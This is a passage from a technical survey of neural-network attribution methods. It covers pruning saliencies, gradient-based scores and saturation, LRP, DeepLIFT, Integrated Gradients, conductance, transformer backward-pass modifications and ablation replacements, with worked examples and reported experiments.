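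These scores used the linear error |target − output|. With the squared error (target − output)², which training minimised, the order reversed, with the rule unit scoring 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The slope of the squared error is twice the remaining error, so it shrinks as the output approaches the target, while the slope of the linear error stays the same size. Networks always learned the exception last. If the remaining error were 0.2 on the exception and 0.01 on each of the other 15 cases, the squared error's slope would be 0.4 for the exception, more than the 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 for the other cases combined.

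There is a more general reason to expect this failure. Closing a unit's gate slightly has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights by the same proportion, so

∂E/∂α = sum over outgoing weights w of (w × ∂E/∂w)

At a minimum of E, every ∂E/∂w is zero, so every unit's estimated relevance is also zero, no matter how much the network depends on the unit. Individual training examples still have nonzero gradients, but these cancel in the total. A first-order score averaged over the training set, using the loss that training minimised, therefore mostly measures how far training was from finished. Mozer and Smolensky avoid this problem by using a different error. Scoring an output such as a logit also avoids it.

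They used the scores to shrink networks. After training a network, they removed the unit with the lowest relevance, trained again, and repeated. One task was to sort drawings of trains into "east" and "west" using seven features, six of which were partly correlated with the answer. Two pairs of features were each enough to solve it. The procedure cut the seven inputs down to one of those pairs in all 100 runs. Random deletion would succeed 9.5% of the time, since only 2 of the 21 possible pairs work, and the other procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs. They were somewhat surprised to find that a network often still met its performance target after losing a hidden unit, even without more training.

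### Second derivatives and single weights

If first derivatives vanish at the end of training, second derivatives are the next thing to try. Le Cun, Denker and Solla used them in *Optimal Brain Damage* to score individual weights. They defined a weight's *saliency* as the change in error caused by deleting it, which is the definition of relevance applied to a weight instead of a unit.

If each weight i changes by a small amount δᵢ, the error changes by approximately

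Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (over pairs with i ≠ j)

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, and hᵢᵢ is its curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The mixed terms hᵢⱼ describe how changing one weight alters the slope for another. Le Cun and colleagues made three simplifications:

- They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so the gᵢ terms are zero.
- They ignored the mixed terms, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate costs.
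- They ignored everything beyond the second derivatives.

Deleting a weight u changes it by −u, so only one term is left:

saliency = ½ × h × u²

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. Deleting the smallest weights first would wrongly remove the 0.1 weight, which has the higher saliency. Rescaling a unit's activation and adjusting its outgoing weights to match changes the size of those weights but not their saliency, because the curvature changes to compensate.

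No curvature is negative at a minimum, so no saliency is negative either. The score measures how much the network depends on a weight but not the direction of the weight's effect, so it cannot identify a weight that pushes against the right answer.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by size, and random deletion raised it so much that the results would not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the prediction diverged as the mixed terms became more important. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before with about 60% of its weights deleted.

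They also used saliencies to inspect an earlier digit network of about 10,000 weights, and found that they could remove its entire second-to-last layer. This made the squared error on the training examples ten times larger but reduced the number of misclassified test digits, so the layer's importance depended on which error was measured.

**Weights that overlap.** Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to leaving out the mixed terms. In every problem they examined, many of these terms were as large as the curvatures. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole matrix H of second derivatives. It also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. The saliency of weight q becomes

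w_q² / (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for that weight. If all the mixed terms are zero, this is the same as the Optimal Brain Damage formula.

For example, suppose two weights have nearly the same effect on the output. Both equal 1, each has a curvature of 1, and the mixed term between them is 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 0.5. In Optimal Brain Surgeon, the diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so each saliency is only 0.095. The saliency is lower because the method deletes one weight and raises the other from 1 to 1.9 to compensate. Deleting both without any adjustment would raise the error by 1.9, nearly twice the sum of the two Optimal Brain Damage scores, which is 1.0.

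Hassibi and Stork compared their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, with others by deleting one weight from small networks trained on XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon chose the right weight in every case. In the network they show in detail, the other methods deleted the wrong weight, and further training could not repair the damage. On three standard logic problems, networks pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon to 14, 15 and 4 weights matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39. The method also reduced a version of NETtalk from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with some retraining, while the error on test words fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

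These results strongly support using the method to prune small networks. Its scores measure what the network would lose after the other weights had adjusted, whereas attribution concerns what each weight contributes in the trained network, before any adjustment. There, the two overlapping weights contribute equally, and neither is close to useless.

The size of H also limits the method. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 1.5 billion weights would need over 10¹⁸ entries. Le Cun and colleagues had kept only the diagonal because they considered the full matrix too large to compute, even for a network with 2,600 weights. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later explored a version that needs less computation and storage, and extended the method to other measures of error.

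### Saturation

The four-unit network has the output F = min(A + B, 1) − 0.5D. At x = 1 its activations are 1, 1, 3 and 1, and F is 0.5 above its baseline. To apply Sanger's product, we must ignore the cap and treat A and B as feeding the output directly, each with a weight of 1. Gradient × activation uses the derivative of F with the cap in place. Since A + B is past the cap, the gradients for A and B are zero.

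| Unit | Weight × activation, ignoring the cap | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Both methods correct the errors that activations alone produced. C, the most active unit, scores zero, and D gets a negative score of the right size. But each column of scores should add up to 0.5, and neither does. The method that ignores the cap gives A and B a total of 2, although the cap lets only 1 through. Gradient × activation gives them no credit, even though F would be −0.5 without them.

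The output has stopped responding to A and B, a condition called *saturation*. The gradient correctly describes what happens near x = 1, where small changes in A have no effect. The mistake comes from multiplying that local rate by the unit's whole activation, as if the rate had been the same all the way up from zero. Following the scores as x increases shows where the two part ways:

| x | F | A | B | D | Sum of the scores |
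|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.200 | 0.600 |
| 0.49 | 0.735 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.245 | 0.735 |
| 0.51 | 0.745 | 0 | 0 | −0.255 | −0.255 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

Up to x = 0.5, the network is linear and the scores are exactly right. Just beyond that point, the scores for A and B drop abruptly to zero, though the output barely changes. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore receive very different attributions even when their outputs are almost the same.

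The missing amount comes from a constant in the capped sum, which can be written with ReLUs as ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1). Beyond the cap both ReLUs are on, so raising A increases both equally and the effects cancel. Only the constant 1 from the second ReLU is left, so near x = 1 the formula is F = 1 − 0.5D, and the 1 belongs to no unit. In a ReLU network without such constants after the scored layer, gradient × activation would always add up to the full output.

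Smooth functions saturate more gradually. The sigmoid, which many early networks used, turns any sum s into a number between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a single unit supplies a sum of 5, the output is 0.993, compared with 0.5 when the unit is at zero, so the unit raises the output by 0.493. But the slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so gradient × activation gives the unit a score of 0.033, and this score shrinks further as the sum grows beyond 5.

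A ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, but this is enough that a derivative-based score can miss a unit that suppresses another. Suppose the output is ReLU(1 − 2A) and A is 1. The output is zero and does not respond to small changes in A, so A scores zero. But if A were zero, the output would be 1, so A has lowered it by 1.

Saturation is particularly dangerous when someone deletes several low-scoring units together. In the four-unit network at x = 0.9, A and B both score zero, but deleting both lowers F from 0.55 to −0.45. Mozer and Smolensky's procedure, which removes one unit at a time and then re-scores the rest, would do better here. With A gone, the sum is 0.9, below the cap, and B's score rises from 0 to 0.9. Re-scoring therefore protects the last unit contributing to the sum, although it cannot show that A and B had both been contributing.

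One way to correct the scores is to average the gradient over several points between the baseline and the actual input, including points where A and B still affect the output. Attribution patching, a method for language models, multiplies a single gradient by the difference between a unit's activations on two inputs, so saturation can distort its scores in the same way.

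## Dividing an output among the units of a layer

In the four-unit network, F rises by 0.5 between the baseline and x = 1, yet the gradient × activation scores sum to −0.5. Several later methods avoid this mismatch by treating the output, or its change from a baseline, as a fixed amount to divide among the units of a layer. Most began as ways to score pixels or words, but they also apply to hidden units because the part of a network above any layer is itself a network, with that layer's activations as its inputs.

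### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP gives the output unit a *relevance* equal to its value, divides that relevance among the units of the layer below, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Every hidden unit therefore receives a relevance, which can serve as its attribution score.

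The shares depend on what each unit sent forward. If unit i sends zᵢⱼ (its activation times a weight) to unit j, and zⱼ is the total that j receives, then

Rᵢ = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

If unit j has a relevance of 6 and receives 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get relevances of 4.5 and 1.5. The shares always add up to Rⱼ, so the relevances in every layer add up to the output. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls this the layer-wise conservation principle. This principle is the same as completeness when the output at the baseline is zero.

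The rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If j receives 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and the shares are 50 and −49 times Rⱼ. A common remedy is to add a constant ε to the size of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets ε to 1 in the classification layer of its network. This makes the rule more stable but the attribution less complete, since with ε = 1 and zⱼ = 2, only two thirds of Rⱼ reaches the layer below.

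LRP doesn't look like a derivative, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, report that without such remedies the original rules match gradient × input up to a scaling factor. We can check this for hidden units in a ReLU network. Suppose that the relevance of each unit j is already its activation times its gradient, so Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. If j is on, its activation equals the total it received, and aⱼ cancels zⱼ:

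Rᵢ = Σ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × aⱼgⱼ = aᵢ × Σ wᵢⱼgⱼ = aᵢgᵢ

If j is off, it adds nothing to either side. The relation holds at the output, where the gradient is 1, so it holds in every layer below. This form of LRP therefore fails under saturation just as gradient × activation does.

The derivation counts the constant b in a unit's sum as part of zⱼ, so the constant takes a share of the relevance. Leaving b out makes the units absorb everything, but then the scores depend on how the network carries out its calculation. Besides the earlier form of the capped sum, ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1), there is a version with only one ReLU:

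min(A + B, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

At x = 1, LRP gives these scores:

| Unit | Constants take a share (either version) | Constants left out, two ReLUs | Constants left out, one ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the one-ReLU version, the ReLU is off at x = 1 and outputs 0. Apart from the constant, the output unit receives only D's −0.5, so D's share is the entire output of 0.5 even though D lowers F. The shares add up to the output, as completeness requires, but D's has the wrong sign and A and B get nothing. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it is little evidence that the individual shares are sensible.

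In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised a general objection based on this kind of problem. They argued that two networks that compute the same function should give their inputs the same attributions, a requirement they call *implementation invariance*, and they constructed a pair of equivalent networks for which LRP gives different attributions.

### DeepLIFT

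DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) divides the change in an output, instead of its value, among a layer's units. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, and records how much each activation differs between the two. The contributions of a layer's units must add up to the difference in the output. Shrikumar et al. call this property "summation-to-delta", and it is the same as completeness.

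For each connection, DeepLIFT calculates a *multiplier*, the contribution divided by the change that produced it. In a weighted sum, the multiplier is just the weight. For a function of one number, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets

multiplier = change in the function's output / change in its input

Multipliers combine like derivatives. We multiply them along each route to the output and add up the routes, so one backward pass is enough.

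In the two-ReLU form of the capped sum, the input to ReLU(A + B) rises from 0 to 2 between the baseline and x = 1, and so does its output, so its multiplier is 1. The input to ReLU(A + B − 1) rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier from A to F is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A and B each score 0.5, C scores 0 and D scores −0.5, for the correct total of 0.5. The one-ReLU version gives the same result. But DeepLIFT also assigns different scores to Sundararajan and colleagues' pair of equivalent networks, because ratios of finite changes don't always combine as derivatives do.

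Using differences also removes the jumps in score that gradients produce. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input gives x a score of zero up to x = 10. At x = 10.1 the score jumps to 10.1, and the constant gets a contribution of −10. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1, which equals the unit's activation. Constants never get a share because they do not change between the two runs.

The Rescale rule can still give a score of zero to a unit that the output depends on. Suppose the output is the smaller of two activations, P and Q, which a network can compute as P − ReLU(P − Q). If P = 3 and Q = 1, with a reference of zero for both, the ReLU's multiplier is 1, so P scores 3 − 3 = 0 and Q scores 1, even though setting P to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

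DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative parts of a ReLU's input separately. It averages the positive part's effect on its own and its effect after the negative part has been added. In this example, the +3 from P changes the ReLU's output by 3 on its own and by 2 when Q's −1 is already there, so its share is 2.5. The same calculation for Q gives −0.5. P therefore scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and Q scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

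Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on simulated DNA, where they knew which letters mattered. They inserted two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, into random sequences of 200 letters and trained a network whose tasks included detecting sequences that contained both. For that task, gradient × input and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern no positive credit. RevealCancel, applied in the fully connected layer, corrected this. These scores were for input letters, but the same mistake can occur wherever a layer responds only if two hidden units are active together.

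### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues took a different route to completeness. *Integrated Gradients* moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient over the whole journey. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and the integral is the average gradient along the line. The factor in front is the difference between input i and its baseline value. If the gradient is constant along the line, the score is the gradient times that difference.

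Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, F changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only F and its gradients.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check this total and use more points if it is too far off.

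Paths other than the straight line also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line partly because it treats interchangeable inputs equally. They also claimed that only their method satisfies a certain set of axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gives four alternative sets of axioms that do identify the method within a class of attribution methods.

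The axioms still allow different ways to divide credit for joint effects. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input along the line from the baseline. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the inputs from baseline to actual value, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

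Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe this disagreement more generally. They separate a network's output into effects that each input has on its own and effects that need several inputs together. The fourteen methods they study differ in the fractions of these effects that go to each input. Their example is a score for "study room" equal to

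3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3, splitting the joint effect three ways. Removing each object in turn gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which adds up to 9 although the score is only 5.

Deng and colleagues propose assigning each individual effect entirely to its own input and each joint effect entirely to the inputs involved. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all satisfy these principles. The principles rule out double counting, but they don't determine how to divide the output in the min example, where two of these methods disagree.

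### From inputs to hidden units

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to hidden units by splitting its gradient with the chain rule. If y stands for each unit of a hidden layer in turn, then

∂F/∂xᵢ = sum over units y of (∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ)

Each term describes the influence of input i that passes through one unit. Putting this into the Integrated Gradients formula and keeping only the term for y gives the amount that flows from input i through y. Adding up the inputs gives the unit's *conductance*:

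Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

To prove completeness, we add up the conductances of all the units in the layer and put the chain rule back together:

Σ_y Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The first step works only if every path from the input to the output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP block, so the conductances of one block's neurons don't account for the whole output unless we also score the information that bypasses the block.

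The formula has a simpler form. Along the straight line, input i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ is just the rate at which the unit's own activation changes. That leaves

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × (dy/dα) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance is Integrated Gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations follow as the input moves. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) also treats the scores of an intermediate layer as an integral along a curve.

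The simpler form also takes less computation. At each step along the line, a program multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step. It then adds up the products over all the steps. Dhamdhere and colleagues needed extra gradient operations that scaled poorly.

In the four-unit network, the input moves from 0 to 1, so x = α and the activations of A, B and D all rise at a rate of 1. While x is below 0.5, A + B is below the cap and the gradient for A is 1. Above 0.5 the gradient is 0. So

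Cond(A) = ∫ from 0 to 0.5 of 1 dα + ∫ from 0.5 to 1 of 0 dα = 0.5

B gets the same score. C's activation rises at a rate of 3, but its gradient is always 0, so its conductance is 0. D has a gradient of −0.5 throughout and scores −0.5. The four scores, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, add up to 0.5, the change in F. With only five steps, taking the gradient at the end of each, A and B would score 0.4 each and the total would be 0.3. This is 0.2 less than the change in F, which shows that five steps are too few.

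The path through a hidden layer is often curved, and its shape affects the scores. Suppose the output is P × Q, with P = x and Q = x², and x moves from 0 to 1. Conductance gives P a score of ∫ α² dα = 1/3 and Q a score of ∫ α × 2α dα = 2/3. A straight line between the same hidden activations would give each of them 1/2. That line passes through P = Q = 0.5, which no input can produce, and this is a good reason to prefer conductance. But a unit's conductance depends on the input's path as well as on the calculation above the layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not claim to prove that their definition is the only reasonable one.

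**Internal influence.** Leino and colleagues had already proposed a score that averages a unit's gradient. In the form that Dhamdhere and colleagues compared with conductance, it is

internal influence of y = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα

Internal influence leaves out how much the unit's activation changes. In the four-unit network, this omission makes no difference because A, B and D each change by exactly 1 and C has a gradient of zero. But if we make A's activation 100 times larger and its outgoing weight 100 times smaller, its conductance stays at 0.5 while its internal influence drops to 0.005.

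Internal influence can also have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a unit with activation −x that feeds the output directly with a weight of 1. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to −1. The unit's conductance is also −1, but its internal influence is +1. Internal influence is a reasonable measure of how sensitive the output is to a unit, but it doesn't measure how much of the output's change came through that unit.

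### Testing conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to Inception, an image-recognition network with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. They used the logit of the predicted class as the output and a black image as the baseline, then added up the conductances of the units in each filter.

For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and removed them one at a time. They calculated the correlation between the conductances and the resulting drops in the logit. They repeated the procedure for the other three measures. They also ran a similar comparison on 100 texts with a network that judges whether a review is positive. Its convolutional layer has 256 filters.

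| Measure | Correlation with removal, images | Correlation with removal, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation did poorly, as expected. According to Dhamdhere and colleagues, internal influence had a negative correlation because its formula leaves out certain factors. One of these factors depends on the numbers that represent the words, and those numbers were mostly negative in this network.

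But gradient × activation scored higher than conductance on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues call its high correlation an artefact of removing filters one at a time. They argue that removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient with a large step, so the test favours measures based on the gradient at the actual input.

The four-unit network supports part of this defence. Because A and B are redundant, removing either one alone leaves F unchanged. The removal effects for A, B, C and D are therefore 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, the same as the gradient × activation scores. Conductance has a correlation of only 0.87 with the removal effects, even though it divides the whole change in F and gradient × activation does not. The perfect correlation for gradient × activation shows only that neither it nor single-unit removal accounts for the redundancy.

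The choice of baseline probably gives gradient × activation a further advantage over conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed a filter by forcing its ReLU units to zero, which is also the baseline that gradient × activation implicitly uses. Conductance measures the change from a black image, for which the filter's activations may still be nonzero.

The defence has limits. If someone wants to know what removing one filter would do, that effect is the right standard, and gradient × activation predicted it better and with less computation. The argument also implies that conductance should do better when several units are removed at once, but a later experiment gives little support for this. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2018 comparison used a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image, and reset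 them all at once to their black-image values. Each method then had to predict the change in the output from the sum of those units' scores.

| Method | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

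Conductance did no better than a single gradient, even though this test removed units in groups and used conductance's own baseline. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 didn't help. Conductance took 564 seconds, compared with about 14 for the single gradient and 15 for default DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the similar errors, and saturation may be uncommon in digit networks, as their 2017 paper suggested. The experiment doesn't refute the explanation for Inception, but nobody tested gradient × activation on that network by removing units in groups.

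In a second experiment on Inception, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in descending order of conductance until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average and 16 at most, and three of the 100 images needed more than ten. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, only five predictions changed. This is strong evidence that conductance finds filters that the prediction depends on. They do not report the same experiment for gradient × activation, so the results don't show whether conductance or gradient × activation is better at finding these filters.

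In their last comparison, they tested whether the scores could identify filters that matter to a whole class. They chose four groups of five labels, such as five kinds of water vessel, and used about 30 images per label to select filters and 20 to test them. For each measure, they selected the filters with the highest combined scores and trained a simple linear classifier on only those filters. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over the four groups; guessing would give 20%.

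| Measure | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Internal influence | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Activation | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |

Conductance led most clearly with five filters, by almost 12 percentage points over gradient × activation. With 20 filters, the gap was 3.4 points on about 400 test images, which could be due to chance. As with the classifier that found the sentiment neuron, success here shows that the filters carry information about the class, but not that Inception used them.

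Conductance over about 4,000 sentences also showed that nearly all the filters in the review network pushed towards either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. Three filters had high conductance for the phrase "not good". Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for other sentences that gave those filters high conductance, and many contained a negation or a qualification.

### Changing the backward pass in transformers

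Conductance and Integrated Gradients need many gradient calculations for each input, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model. An alternative is to go back to one backward pass and change how it treats the operations that distort gradients. In a transformer, normalisation, multiplication and attention cause most of this distortion.

*Normalisation* rescales the residual stream by dividing every number in it by their overall size. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result unchanged. The gradient × activation scores through this step must therefore add up to zero, whatever the output is. For the two numbers 3 and 4, the overall size is √((3² + 4²)/2), or about 3.54, and the first normalised number is 0.85. Gradient × activation attributes +0.54 of it to the 3 and −0.54 to the 4.

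Multiplication causes double counting. In many recent models, an MLP neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) is g multiplied by a sigmoid of g. If u = 3 and g = 2, the activation is 5.28. Gradient × activation gives 5.28 to u and 6.54 to g, a total of 11.83, because it credits each with an effect that depends on both.

RelP (Jafari and colleagues, 2025) replaces these steps with simpler ones during the backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed the method at the same time and applied it to individual neurons. They use four rules:

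- Treat the size by which normalisation divides as a constant.
- Treat the sigmoid inside SiLU as a constant.
- Treat the attention pattern, which determines how much each position reads from every other, as a constant.
- Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such quantities.

The forward pass stays the same, so the model's output doesn't change. A unit's score is this modified gradient times either the unit's activation or the difference between that activation and a baseline.

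These rules fix both numerical examples. Holding the divisor constant in the normalisation example attributes the whole 0.85 to the 3. For the neuron, holding the sigmoid constant gives u and g 5.28 each, and halving reduces this to 2.64 each, so the shares add up to the activation. The method is complete with a baseline of zero if the model has no added constants, but it may not be when the baseline is another input. For example, if u rises from 1 to 3 and g from 1 to 2, their product rises by 5, but multiplying each difference by half the gradient gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

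Because RelP freezes the attention pattern, it gives no credit to units that affect the output only by changing which words an attention head attends to. It therefore suits questions about what information a head moves better than questions about why the head reads from a particular word. In practice, this limitation seems acceptable for ranking neurons, since Arora and colleagues found smaller faithful circuits with RelP than with Integrated Gradients, using one backward pass instead of ten.

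AttnLRP, an earlier extension of LRP to transformers by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), does send relevance through the attention pattern. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value vector it multiplies. It then passes the attention weight's share back through a linear approximation of the softmax that produced the weight.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) handles redundancy inside that softmax. Suppose a head reads the same information, worth 1 to the output, from two positions with raw attention scores of 5, and reads nothing useful from a third position with a score of 0. Lowering either high score mostly shifts attention to the other high-scoring position, so the output's gradient with respect to each is only about 0.0017. GIM calculates this gradient as if the attention were spread more evenly, which makes each position's contribution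 easier to see. Like RelP, it also holds the normalisation divisor constant and reduces gradients at products.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) applied AttnLRP to Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to look for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese. For each language, they chose neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few extreme values, rather than simply those with the most relevance. They then set the chosen neurons' outputs to zero.

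Removing the Vietnamese set of neurons lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 22.3%, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it only to 36.0%. The questions have four options, so without the Vietnamese set the model did no better than guessing. But these neurons are not specific to Vietnamese, because removing them also lowered accuracy on an English exam from 45.8% to 35.2%, nearly as much as when Le and Li removed the English set (34.8%).

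The Chinese set failed, because removing it lowered accuracy on a Chinese exam less than removing random neurons did (from 34.7% to 33.1%, compared with 31.7% for random neurons). The selection step may be at fault rather than AttnLRP, since a neuron can contribute steadily to every Chinese sentence without ever producing an extreme value. The model was also not far above chance on that exam before any neurons were removed, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

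## Switching units off

Le and Li used ablation to check scores that they had calculated another way, but the method can also produce scores of its own. The experimenter fixes a unit's activation at some value c, runs the network again on the same input, and records

effect of the unit = F with the unit intact − F with the unit fixed at c

The weights stay the same, and every later layer recalculates its activations from the altered activation. Ablation therefore directly measures the effect of switching a unit off, which Mozer and Smolensky's derivative estimates.

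### What to put in the unit's place

The next layer always needs a number from the unit, so removing the unit means choosing a replacement. There are four common choices:

- *Zero ablation* uses zero.
- *Mean ablation* uses the unit's average activation over a set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses its activation on another input, picked at random.
- *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that does the least damage on average.

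*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the last of these. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the unit's activation carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by false information in the replacement. The network may process the input as if it were a different one, or the replacement may conflict with the other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training. To find out how much the network needs the unit's information, we want to measure deletion alone.

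None of the four replacements depends on the input, so they all delete the same information. If one does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson prove that no such replacement can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the unit is fixed at a, and let a* be the value that minimizes g. The average loss under a random replacement is the average of g(a) over the values it can take, which cannot be lower than g(a*).

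The four-unit network shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and we remove A and B together. When we resample, we take both units' activations from the same other input.

| Replacement for A and B | Effect at x = 1 | Average squared change in F, all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.667 |
| Resampled | 0.25 on average | 0.208 |
| Mean (0.5 each) | 0 | 0.167 |
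| Optimal constant (0.375 each) | 0.25 | 0.104 |

With mean ablation, A and B appear to do nothing at x = 1, because two activations of 0.5 are enough to reach the cap. At x = 0, the same replacement gives F = 1 instead of 0. The optimal constants add up to 0.75, the average value of the capped sum. They do the least damage over all inputs, but not on every input, as the row for the mean shows.

Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They removed each attention head and MLP block in turn and tested the model on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss caused by optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss caused by mean ablation, 17.7% of that caused by resampling and 11.1% of that caused by zero ablation. By their argument, about nine tenths of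 the damage from zero ablation was typically spoofing. But optimal ablation requires finding the constant by gradient descent, separately for each component and task.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero too aggressive a replacement, because all the components of a transformer share the residual stream, so zeroing a head that is irrelevant to the task can still disturb later heads that matter. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting filters of an image network to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. A likely reason is that ReLU filters often output zero in ordinary use, whereas a filter that fires strongly on a few images may rarely output its mean.

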